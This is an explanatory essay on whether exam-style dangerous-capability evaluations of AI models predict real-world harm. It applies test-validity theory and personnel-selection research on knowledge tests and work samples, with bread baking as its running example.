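# Do exam-style questions predict real-world dangerous capability in AI systems?

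## Exam questions, hazardous tasks and the inference between them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm, or help a person cause it, for example by making a pathogen or breaking into a defended network. Many of these evaluations are exams, and a high score does not always predict success at the real task. OpenAI's o3, a model from the first half of 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of an international expert report. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices given o3 and other models of its generation were no more likely to complete a multi-step laboratory workflow than novices who had only the internet.

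Both results can be right, because an exam score and completed laboratory work are different things, and inferring one from the other takes several steps.

### Who runs the evaluations, and why so many are exams

AI developers run many of these evaluations themselves and publish the results in the technical documents released with a new model. Outside bodies also run them, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the research organisation RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. They suggest that outside evaluators may deserve more trust, since a company can have an incentive to under-report, but found that outsiders test less often and may not get the newest models before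 release. SecureBio does assess some models before release, and compares their answers with those of human specialists.

By Ho and Berg's count, exam-style question sets with automatic marking made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The reasons are mostly practical. Once written, the questions cost little to put to another model, and marking is almost mechanical. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model, and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer. Nobody has to handle a pathogen, and the question writers can avoid dangerous detail. For example, the virology test reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out explicitly hazardous material.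 Ho and Berg add that question sets are the only evaluations whose results readers can easily compare across companies and over time. A laboratory trial needs premises, volunteers and weeks of supervision, and by the time it ends the developers have usually released a newer model.

Complete pieces of real work are much rarer. Bean and colleagues found them in fewer than one benchmark in ten.

### Five ways to test a baker

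Baking bread is a harmless skill that shows how the main kinds of test differ.

An exam-style question is self-contained, has a fixed answer or marking key, and calls for a single response. For example, a question might describe a loaf with a dark crust and a gummy middle and ask which of four causes is most likely, and the candidate can answer without baking anything.

In a work sample test, the candidate does a representative part of the real job under standard conditions. In a test for bakers, for example, every candidate gets the same risen dough, the same type of oven and one hour, and an examiner judges the loaf.

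In an agentic evaluation, a model uses tools over many steps to complete a task. If the task were baking bread, the tools might be a recipe database, a supplier's website and a programmable bread machine. The model would have to order the ingredients, set the machine, read its sensors and change the programme if the first loaf collapsed.

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who don't. For example, a trial of bread baking might randomly split two hundred beginners into two equal groups, give both groups the internet but only one the model, and count the edible loaves each group bakes. The uplift is the difference between the two counts.

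Finally, an end-to-end task runs from the goal to the finished result, and the worker does every step. For example, someone with an empty kitchen who wants bread by Saturday must choose a recipe, buy flour, find an oven, notice on Friday night that the yeast is dead, and start again.

These categories overlap, which causes some confusion in discussions of AI risk. An uplift trial compares groups, and the organisers can build one around any task, including an exam, so a reader learns little from the term without knowing what the participants had to do. "End-to-end" describes how much of the job the test contains. A trial is not end-to-end if the organisers supply the materials and prepare the equipment, even if the participants make a real product.

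### What makes a test valid

The professional standards for educational and psychological testing, quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given reading of the scores for a given use. By this definition, a test can be valid only for a particular reading and use of its scores. The bread quiz may be a good way to find out which apprentices skipped the theory classes but a poor way to choose a head baker.

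Older textbooks divided validity into three types, and the terms are still in use. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a primer for people who teach and examine health professionals, describes the three types and the evidence needed for each.

Content validity depends on whether the questions are a relevant and representative sample of the tasks in the field. A baking exam with ninety questions on wheat varieties and none on kneading lacks it. Reviewers can judge content validity largely from how the questions were chosen and written, without testing anyone.

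Criterion-related validity is how closely the scores track the criterion, the real outcome the test is supposed to predict. To measure it, a researcher gives the quiz to fifty bakers, has judges rate their loaves, and calculates the correlation between the scores and the ratings.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It matters most when there is no definitive standard to check scores against, and the evidence for it is indirect. For example, scores should agree with other measures of the same ability, and experts should do better than novices.

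Some authors add "face validity", which means that a test looks right, as an exam full of laboratory vocabulary does. Cook and Hatala discourage the term, and compare judging a test by its appearance to judging a car's speed by its colour.

This scheme is hard to apply to dangerous capabilities because the criterion is a working weapon or a successful attack, which no responsible evaluator will produce to check an exam. Evaluators therefore have to rely on content and construct evidence, and on safer tasks that stand in for the real outcome. Benchmark designers in general have not supplied much of this evidence. In Bean and colleagues' review of language model benchmarks, which was not limited to dangerous capabilities, 53.4% of papers offered some evidence of construct validity and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

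### From a score to a decision

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), the American measurement theorist Michael Kane complained that lists of validity types left out the most important instruction. Researchers had detailed guidance on how to collect each kind of evidence but hardly any on which kind a particular case required. Kane compared them to the pilot in an old joke who tells the passengers that the compass is broken and the plane is lost, but that they are making excellent time.

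Kane's remedy was to write out the reasoning from the score to the conclusion, including every assumption, and then look for evidence on the most doubtful assumptions. Kane called the first part the interpretive argument and the second the validity argument. This approach guards against the common temptation to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get and treat it as a complete answer.

Cook and Hatala describe a version of the argument with four inferences. Scoring goes from a performance to a mark. Generalisation goes from the mark on these questions to performance across everything the test might have asked. Extrapolation goes from performance on the test to performance in real life, and the decision inference goes from there to some action. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) describes a version with six inferences for an English-language test. Each inference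 can fail on its own. Scoring fails if the answer key is wrong. Generalisation to baking questions as a whole fails if a bread exam asks only about sourdough. Extrapolation can fail because a candidate who knows everything about dough may still be clumsy at handling it.

The decision based on a score can be wrong even when every earlier inference is sound. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is reliable and its results are strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet many doctors no longer recommend it for screening, because it often gives raised results in men without cancer, leads to unnecessary biopsies, and finds cancers whose treatment often doesn't help the patient. Kane later stated the general rule that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use of that score.

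Machine learning's theory is best developed for generalisation. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt Kane's approach to benchmarks and write the pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. Three assumptions are enough if the inference is only that a model would do about as well on new questions of the same kind. The test questions must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be independent draws from one population of questions; and there must be enough of them. If a model gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 questions and about five with 400.

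However many questions are added, they do not support the next inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that any claim beyond the benchmark's own kind of question needs further assumptions, and that researchers who cannot support those assumptions should narrow the claim. The further claims are large for an exam on hazardous knowledge, where Kane's single step of extrapolation becomes at least three. With human exams, the same person takes the exam and then does the job, but after a model takes an exam, the model may do the work with tools attached, or a human who consults it may do the work instead. The work may also take place in a wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals.

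| Link | Kane's inference | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| From answers to a score | Scoring | Checks on the answer key and on how markers treat refusals |
| From the score to similar questions | Generalisation | How the authors sampled the questions; whether the model saw them in training |
| From questions to multi-step work | Extrapolation | Agentic evaluations and work samples with the same model |
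| From the model's own work to a person using it | Extrapolation | Uplift trials |
| From paper to laboratory | Extrapolation | Trials in which people do the physical work |
| From all of this to a safety decision | Decision | The costs of restricting a safe model and of releasing a dangerous one |

Even a physical trial leaves out parts of the real task. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that laboratory evaluations may miss some of the complexity of real weapons development, and Ho and Berg mention one obvious omission, the difficulty of obtaining a well-equipped laboratory without anyone noticing.

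Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a chain of inference may fail even when separate studies support each link. Kane had written that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", and Reynolds replies that someone must first show that the links connect. Suppose one team shows that model A answers virology questions well, and another shows that students with model B finish a cloning exercise faster. Both findings may be sound, and both are about "AI and biology", but the first doesn't supply a premise for the second. To connect them, the studies must match in the system tested, the people, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or someone must supply evidence to bridge the differences.

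Reynolds cites vendors of legal research software who advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented content), based on how they had built them. When researchers later tested such tools, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

One problem is that a high exam score can reflect different abilities. A model that does well on a virology exam might be good at virology, or only at answering troubleshooting questions that experts have written in clear technical language. Both explanations predict the same exam answers, but they predict different results when a beginner gives a muddled description of a cloudy flask. More exam questions of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

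### Knowing, doing and helping

Dangerous capability can mean what a model knows, what it can do alone, or what a person can do with it, and discussions often conflate the three. Exam-style questions directly test what a model knows, while agentic evaluations test what it can do alone and uplift trials test what a person can do with it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes its virology and pathogen tests as measures of knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* separates some of these capabilities, with separate findings for answering open-ended science questions, for writing and troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and for completing software tasks without human help.

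Exam scores can overstate or understate what people can do with a model. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, so a knowledgeable model can be of little use to them. An expert who can spot the errors and supply the missing steps might get further with the same model than either would alone.

Which question matters most depends on the hazard. A model can in principle break into a network by itself, so its performance alone may be enough to judge much of the risk. Making a pathogen still takes physical work, usually by people, so the third question matters more there. According to Ho and Berg, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that the company invoked for its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025 concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. That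 threshold is about what people can do with a model, but much of the published evidence came from question sets that the model answered on its own.

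## How to measure whether a test predicts an outcome

Researchers can, in principle, measure whether question sets like these predict what people can do. They need two numbers for every candidate, a test score and a result on the real outcome, and a measure of how closely the two are related. Psychologists who study hiring tests have worked on this since at least the 1940s, and evaluators of AI models can borrow most of their methods.

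### Correlation

The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose five bakers score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a quiz, and judges rate their loaves 3, 2, 5, 4 and 6. Subtracting the average quiz score from each baker's score, and the average rating from each baker's rating, gives two differences per baker. Multiplying each baker's two differences together and adding up the five products gives 16. The largest total possible with scores and ratings this spread out is 20, so r is 16/20, or 0.8. An r of 0 would mean no straight-line relationship between quiz scores and ratings, and a negative r would mean that bakers with higher quiz scores tended to get lower ratings.

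An expectancy table shows how useful a test is more clearly than r alone, by giving the share of people at each level of test score who go on to succeed. Cucina, Berger and Busciglio (2017), in *Communicating Criterion-Related Validity Using Expectancy Charts*, calculate such tables from r by assuming that both sets of scores follow bell curves. In the table here, success means reaching the top fifth on the outcome, which 20% of people at every score level would do if the test were useless. The figures for r = 0.3 and r = 0.5 are from their paper, and those for r = 0.8 come from applying their method.

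| Test score | Succeed if r = 0.3 | Succeed if r = 0.5 | Succeed if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 33% | 44% | 65% |
| Second-highest fifth | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| Middle fifth | 19% | 17% | 8% |
| Second-lowest fifth | 15% | 10% | 2% |
| Lowest fifth | 10% | 4% | under 1% |

At a correlation of r = 0.3, the highest scorers are more than three times as likely to succeed as the lowest, but two in three of the highest scorers still fail. American college admissions rely on correlations of about this size. *Utility of Alternative Effect Size Statistics* (Zhang, 2018) used data in which scores on the ACT entrance exam correlated with college grades at 0.295. At 0.5, the highest scorers are ten times as likely to succeed as the lowest. At 0.8, the lowest scorers almost never succeed, but about a third of the highest scorers still fail.

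Some writers square r to get the share of the variation in outcomes that the test accounts for. At r = 0.3 that share is only 9%, which makes the test sound worthless despite the threefold difference in the table.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a report on measuring how well American soldiers and sailors do their jobs, gives an invented example of 400 people whose test scores correlate with job performance at r = 0.40. Among the high scorers, 98% do at least adequate work, 45% do better than average work and 15% do superior work. The claim that high scorers on this test usually succeed is therefore true only if success means at least adequate work.

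Tests with the same r can behave differently. In *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, Allred (1991) constructed two sets of 1,000 people, each with r = 0.65. In one set, everybody in the top four bands of test scores succeeded, while low scorers' results ranged from terrible to excellent. In the other, low scorers did consistently badly and high scorers' results were unpredictable. For an exam on dangerous knowledge, this pattern, which can't be determined from r, would decide whether false alarms or missed dangers were more common.

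### Unreliable measurements

Measurements contain error. Two judges may disagree about the same loaf, and a baker may have a bad day. The reliability of a measure, from 0 to 1, is the degree to which it would agree with a repeat of itself. Random error in either the test or the outcome measure weakens the correlation between them, an effect known as attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome measure)

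If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, a researcher should expect to observe about 0.40.

Researchers often rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. The National Research Council did this for sailors who look after ships' engines, whose scores on a written test of job knowledge correlated at 0.43 with their scores on a hands-on test. The hands-on test had an estimated reliability of 0.72, and the Council assumed 0.85 for the written one. Dividing 0.43 by the square root of 0.72 × 0.85, which is 0.78, gives an estimated true correlation of 0.55.

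That figure estimates how closely knowledge and hands-on skill would correlate if both were measured perfectly. It overstates how well the test predicts skill in practice, because anyone making decisions with the test has to use actual scores, which contain errors. To estimate how well those scores predict skill, the Council explains, the analyst should correct only for error in the outcome measure. This correction divides 0.43 by the square root of 0.72, which gives 0.51.

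Either correction is accurate only if the reliability estimate is. If an analyst assumed a reliability of 0.50 for the hands-on test instead of 0.72, the corrected figure would rise from 0.55 to 0.66 without any new evidence about the sailors. Assuming a less reliable outcome measure makes the test look more predictive. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, warn that an analyst who picks the lower of two reliability estimates to be cautious is making the stronger claim.

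An evaluator can estimate an exam's reliability fairly easily by giving the same AI model the same questions again. Estimating a laboratory trial's reliability would require repeating the trial with new volunteers.

### A narrow range of candidates

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when the people in a study differ less from one another than the people the test is meant for. For example, a bakery that hires only people with high quiz scores may later find that its staff's scores hardly correlate with the quality of their bread. The quiz could still be a good predictor among all applicants, whose scores vary more.

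The standard correction uses the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If u is the standard deviation among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired, then:

corrected r = (u × r) / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

For example, if r is 0.30 among the bakery's staff and applicants' scores are one and a half times as spread out as the staff's, the corrected r is 0.43. This version of the formula assumes that the bakery hired on the quiz alone, which Sackett and colleagues say almost never happens. Versions for mixed methods of hiring also depend on the ratio of the two spreads.

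A wrong ratio can badly distort the corrected r. If the real ratio is 1.1, the corrected r is 0.33, but an analyst who borrows a ratio of 2 from another study will report 0.53. According to Sackett and colleagues, personnel researchers made this kind of mistake for decades by taking ratios from studies that compared applicants with recruits and applying them to studies of existing staff, few of whom had been hired using the test in question. Some others in the field dispute part of this criticism. When the ratio is unknown, Sackett and colleagues recommend leaving r uncorrected and stating that it is probably too low.

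Corrections can account for most of a published correlation. The National Research Council lists correlations between the US armed forces' entrance test and hands-on performance in 23 military jobs. Correcting for range restriction raised the median from 0.26 to 0.38, and raised the correlation for Air Force specialists in precision measuring equipment from 0.28 to 0.66. The Council asked researchers to report both the corrected and uncorrected figures, which lets readers see how much the correction added.

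Studies of AI models can also cover too wide a range. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether four well-known benchmarks of common sense predicted performance on eight other language tasks. The 23 models they tested had between one billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In such a group, a benchmark's correlation can be high partly because the benchmark separates small models from large ones, which is little help to someone deciding about the newest and largest models. By the same formula, with u = 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 in a mixed group falls to about 0.55 among models whose scores are half as spread out.

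In the extreme case, called saturation, the best models all score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them. School exams can have the same problem. *Difficulties in evaluating the predictive validity of selection tests* describes how selective universities added admissions tests because A-levels, the main English school-leaving exams, no longer distinguished between the strongest candidates.

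### What ten models can show

A study of hiring tests may include hundreds of people, but a study of AI models may include only ten or twenty models. With so few, the true correlation could be far from the measured value of r.

To calculate a 95% interval for r, researchers usually convert it to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetrical, using the formula z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For r = 0.8, z is 1.10. With ten models, the standard error is 0.38 and the interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.84, which converts back to an r between about 0.34 and 0.95. An exam with an r of 0.34 predicts only slightly better than the 0.3 column of the expectancy table shows, while one with an r of 0.95 predicts far better than the 0.8 column shows. With 100 models, the interval for r would shrink to between 0.72 and 0.86.

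Weaker correlations are harder to distinguish from zero. If ten models give r = 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.78, so the study can't show that better exam scores go with better performance.

Gevers and Daelemans used 23 models, more than twice as many, but their estimates are still rough. One of their benchmarks, WinoGrande, tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to. It correlated at 0.88 with a task about characters who hold false beliefs, while a paraphrased version correlated at only 0.35. The formula above gives an interval of about 0.7 to 0.95 for the original and just below zero to about 0.7 for the paraphrase. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent cases. The models came from only six families, and models in a family tend to share training data and design.

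Expectancy tables that count actual successes need even more data than r does. Cucina and colleagues simulated 10,000 studies of 151 people each, in which higher test scores always improved the chance of success and the true correlation was 0.26. When test-takers were divided into fifths by score, at least one group had a lower success rate than the next lower-scoring group in 87.4% of the studies. An evaluator who saw that pattern in a real study might wrongly conclude that the test was erratic.

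### When nobody can observe the outcome

So far the outcome has been a loaf of bread, which judges can taste, but many outcomes are harder to measure. Psychologists call this the criterion problem. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, calls it one of the most important and most difficult problems in personnel research. Researchers can measure job performance in many ways, but they generally have no ultimate standard to show which is right. They therefore choose a stand-in, such as supervisors' ratings or grades in training, and check how well the test predicts it.

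A stand-in may omit part of the real outcome, as training grades do when they ignore how well trainees handle equipment. Psychologists call this criterion deficiency. A stand-in may also reflect something irrelevant, which they call criterion contamination. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), published by SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions more highly. The test appears to predict good decisions, but the score influenced the rating.

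Contamination is most misleading when the same irrelevant factor affects both the test and the stand-in. In the military data, the National Research Council compared how well written aptitude tests predicted two stand-ins for job performance, a written test of job knowledge and a hands-on test. The aptitude tests predicted the written test better in all 13 jobs, as we would expect if some people are simply good at written tests. An AI exam checked only against other exams could likewise look more predictive than it is. Gevers and Daelemans set all eight of their outcome tasks as multiple-choice questions, which should have made the tasks easier for benchmarks to predict. Even so, a model's rank on the benchmarks differed from its rank on the tasks by six places on average.

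The choice and weighting of tasks in a stand-in also matter. The Marine Corps' hands-on test for riflemen combined many tasks, and recruits' general aptitude scores correlated at 0.51 with land navigation, 0.13 with live rifle fire and 0.02 with hand grenades. Giving navigation more weight would have made the aptitude test look more valid. The Marine Corps based its weights on experts' judgements of how much each task mattered in a rifleman's job. People who design a harmless stand-in for weapons work must make the same choices with far less experience of the job.

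Some outcomes are also too rare to use. If every candidate fails, the outcome doesn't vary and there is no correlation to calculate.

For weapons, evaluators always have to use a stand-in for the dangerous task, and an exam that correlates strongly with the stand-in may not correlate strongly with the task itself. Suppose an exam correlates at 0.7 with a harmless laboratory exercise, and the exercise correlates at 0.7 with success at the dangerous task. If the exam is related to the dangerous task only through whatever the exercise measures, the correlation between them is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. This illustrates Reynolds's warning that links which are sound separately may not connect. If both correlations were 0.9, the lowest possible value would be 0.62, so a very good stand-in does help. But nobody can measure the correlation between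 the exercise and the dangerous task, so evaluators have to argue for it from how closely the two resemble each other.

### Order and level

Correlation is also limited because it depends only on how models compare with one another, which would be true even with perfect measurements of thousands of models. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on an exam, and then complete one, two and three steps of a ten-step task. The correlation is 1, although no model came close to finishing. If they had instead completed eight, nine and ten steps, the correlation would still be 1, but the best model would have finished the task.

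Testing has long distinguished between ranking people and measuring what they can do. According to ASCD's *Criterion Referenced Measurement Half a Century Wasted*, the American professor Glaser tested trainee bomber crews during the Second World War with methods designed mainly to compare the trainees with one another. In 1963 he questioned whether such methods made sense where teaching had succeeded. If a whole crew has learned to do its job, how its members rank hardly matters. *Setting Standards* adds that taking the top candidates "does not guarantee the skill level of any of them". The National Research Council's *Measuring Job Competency* (1991) called for military test scores that show how much of a job a person can do well, because scores at the time mostly showed how recruits compared with one another.

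An evaluator who can run only one laboratory trial might sensibly choose the model that ranked highest on the exam. But a safety threshold normally concerns a level of capability, such as whether a model could significantly help a novice make a weapon. To connect exam scores to such a threshold, researchers need to know how often models with each score, or people using those models, complete the task, and they need cases on both sides of the threshold. If no model has yet succeeded, researchers can't tell from the data what score would go with success. If a new model scores higher than every model in the earlier study, any prediction about it assumes that the relationship between score and success continues beyond the tested range.

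## Knowledge tests and work samples as predictors of job performance

Employers have an easier version of this problem, because they can hire people and see how well they do the job. Psychologists have compared hiring tests with later job performance since the first decade of the twentieth century. Their studies cover written knowledge tests and work samples.

### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished between signs and samples. A sign is evidence of a general quality that should help in the job, such as intelligence or conscientiousness. A sample is a piece of the behaviour the job requires. A bakery could look for a sign by giving applicants a reasoning test, or take a sample by having them bake bread.

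Samples should predict job performance better than signs because they rely less on theory. A sign works only if the test measures the intended quality and that quality matters in the job. A representative hour of baking should take much the same mixture of knowledge, dexterity and patience as the baker's job, whatever that mixture is. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, call it a well-established principle that past performance is the best predictor of future performance.

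Written tests of job knowledge are harder to classify. Schmidt and Hunter mention tests on metal-cutting tools for machinists, and others on basic organic chemistry. The questions cover material from the job, but answering them doesn't involve doing the job's tasks. If work samples predict performance well because they reproduce what workers do, they should predict it better than knowledge tests, but if a test only has to cover the content of the job, the two should predict it about equally well.

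### The estimates of 1998 and 2022

Schmidt and Hunter drew on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, to summarise 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. Their paper became a standard reference, with more than 6,500 citations by 2023. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and concluded that psychologists had substantially overestimated how well many hiring tests predict job performance.

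| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of r | Sackett and colleagues' estimate of r | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, usually drawn from an analysis of the job, and interviewers score the answers by a fixed procedure. The last column shows how much validity varies across settings in the revised estimates. The upper limits in that column for the three kinds of test assume that results spread equally far above and below the average.

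The correlation for work samples fell the most, from 0.54 to 0.33. At 0.54, 46% of people in the top fifth on the test reach the top fifth on the job, compared with 35% at 0.33. These percentages were calculated with the same method as the expectancy table in the last section.

### Why the figures fell

For cognitive ability, the main reason is statistical. The 1998 figure of 0.51 included a correction for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues argue that researchers took the size of such corrections from studies of applicants and wrongly applied it to studies of existing staff, which made up about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses.

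Sackett and colleagues also worked out when past hiring would narrow the range of scores enough to matter in a study of existing staff. The test under study would have to correlate at about 0.7 or more with the method used to hire them, and the employer would have to have hired no more than about one applicant in ten. Different kinds of hiring test almost always correlate at less than 0.5, so the researchers made no correction for this narrowing where they lacked good information about the applicants.

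In a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, Sackett and colleagues found a still lower correlation between cognitive ability and job performance, averaging 0.16, or 0.23 after corrections. The studies behind the 1998 figure were all at least 50 years old, and most covered manufacturing jobs. Employers now also judge people on teamwork and helpfulness, which may depend less on cognitive ability.

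The figure for work samples fell for a different reason. Schmidt and Hunter wrote in their notes that they lacked the data to correct the figures for work samples or job knowledge tests for range restriction, so there was no correction to remove. The revised figure for work samples matches the one in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005), which went back to the original studies, excluded the unsound ones and added newer ones.

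Roth and colleagues found serious problems in the older evidence. An important early review counted written knowledge tests as work samples. Some studies compared only the best and worst thirds of workers, which exaggerates the correlation. In other studies, the person who judged an employee's performance already knew the employee's work sample score or had given the test. Six correlations with this flaw averaged 0.69.

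Without the flawed studies, the average correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for error in the performance measures. Studies published up to 1982 averaged 0.40 after that correction, and later ones averaged 0.31.

The smaller fall for job knowledge tests, from 0.48 to 0.40, can't come from removing a range restriction correction either. It could come from using a different set of studies or a different correction for error in the performance ratings.

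### Objections to the revision

The psychologists In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth objected that existing staff can also have a narrow range of scores, and described conditions in which the effect would be large. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they support correcting a study whenever the necessary information is available. Most published studies lack this information because they don't report how the employer originally chose its staff. Sackett and colleagues accept that the conditions Oh and colleagues describe can occur, but consider them uncommon.

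Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran criticised the revision more strongly. Like Oh and colleagues, they reject its premise that corrections calculated from data on applicants may not suit studies of existing staff. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett's team answers that this premise follows from the standard correction formulas. The critics' position is still plausible, because staff can become more alike for reasons unrelated to a hiring test. For example, people who struggle in a job often leave it.

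Older evidence partly supports each side. Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) reviewed studies published between 1964 and 1982 and found that tests predicted performance about equally well in studies of existing staff and in studies that followed applicants into the job. This suggests that range restriction affects both kinds of study about equally, as the critics maintain. But correlations were lower in studies where employers had used the test to choose whom to hire, which is where Sackett and colleagues expect range restriction to be severe.

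The dispute matters most for cognitive ability tests. Sackett and colleagues calculated how well six hiring methods together would predict job performance. With the old estimates, dropping the cognitive ability test reduced the combined correlation from 0.66 to 0.46, but with the new ones it fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, conclude that leaving these tests out generally reduces validity little or not at all. Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, who are among the critics, joined Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues in arguing for the continued use of such tests in hiring and admissions (*In defence of cognitive ability testing*, 2025).

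If the critics are right, general ability tests may predict performance about as well as job-specific tests do, as the 1998 figures implied. Roth and colleagues caution that their figure for work samples is hard to compare with corrected figures for other tests, because they had too little information to correct it for range restriction.

### Knowledge tests against work samples

In the revised figures, knowledge tests predict job performance better than work samples do, at 0.40 against 0.33. This is some evidence against the theory that the best test is a piece of the job, because a written exam seems to do at least as well as a practical one.

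Knowledge tests' lead over work samples is too small to show that they are better predictors. Of people who score in the top fifth on a knowledge test, 38% would also be in the top fifth for job performance, compared with 35% for a work sample. Results also vary a lot between settings. If validities follow a bell curve for each kind of test, a randomly chosen work sample would predict better than a randomly chosen knowledge test about one time in three.

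Analysts' assumptions can also change the figures by more than half the size of this gap. Assessment centres are a form of work sample, used mainly for managers, in which candidates spend a day or more on exercises such as business games. Sackett and colleagues first estimated their validity at 0.29, assuming that the performance ratings had a reliability of 0.60. When they instead assumed a reliability of 0.46, a figure specific to managers' ratings, the estimate rose to 0.33.

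If knowledge tests predict job performance as well as work samples do, part of the reason may be who took the tests. Roth and colleagues found only one correlation from a study of job applicants. The job knowledge figure, like most of this research, probably also rests mainly on people already in the job. These people learned the facts and practised the skills together. A baker who knows why loaves collapse has probably seen many collapse, so the baker's score on a knowledge test partly reflects practice. The same score might predict much less for someone who had only read about baking, or for an AI model.

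Schmidt and Hunter's evidence on experience fits this explanation. Among workers with up to five years in a job, experience correlated 0.47 with work sample scores and 0.33 with supervisors' ratings. After about five years, further experience added little.

### From ability through knowledge to performance

Knowledge may also be a large part of what makes people good at their jobs. John Hunter, who co-wrote the 1998 paper, studied this with path analysis. In this method, researchers draw an arrow from each supposed cause to its effect and use the correlations in their data to estimate the strength of each arrow. They calculate the strength of an indirect route by multiplying the strengths of the arrows along it.

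In Hunter's model, cognitive ability improves job performance mainly by helping people acquire job knowledge. Suppose the effect of ability on knowledge is 0.6 and the effect of knowledge on performance is 0.5. The indirect effect of ability on performance, through knowledge, is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. Schmidt and Hunter report that the direct effect is about 20% as large as the indirect effect in jobs without supervisory duties, or 0.06 in this example, and about half as large in supervisors' jobs, or 0.15.

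Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, applied this kind of analysis to four studies with 1,474 people in total. Job knowledge had the strongest effect on work sample performance. Experience had a substantial direct effect on knowledge and a smaller one on work sample performance. The paper limits its conclusions to moderately complex jobs where people average two or three years' experience, so it can't show how well people with knowledge but no practice would perform.

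In the same analysis, job knowledge affected supervisors' ratings several times as strongly as work sample performance did. Supervisors may notice knowledge more easily, since they hear employees answer questions but may seldom watch a whole task. If so, most studies of hiring tests favour knowledge tests, because they use supervisors' ratings as the measure of job performance. But knowledge might also help with planning and rare problems that a short work sample leaves out, in which case supervisors are right to reward it.

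Roth and colleagues found that work samples predicted objective measures of performance about as well as they predicted supervisors' ratings. The corrected correlations differed by only 0.04. We would expect a larger difference if relying on ratings made work samples look less predictive than they are, so this result is some evidence against that explanation.

Path analysis also requires researchers to choose the direction of each causal arrow before estimating its strength, and correlations alone can't confirm the choice. For example, good workers may get more varied tasks and learn more as a result, so performance could increase knowledge as well as depend on it.

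### What people can do and what they usually do

In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli distinguished between maximum job performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest, and typical job performance, which is what they do from day to day. People show their maximum performance when they know they are being assessed, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly. A work sample usually meets all three conditions, whereas a supervisor's rating covers months of ordinary work, in which some people try harder than others.

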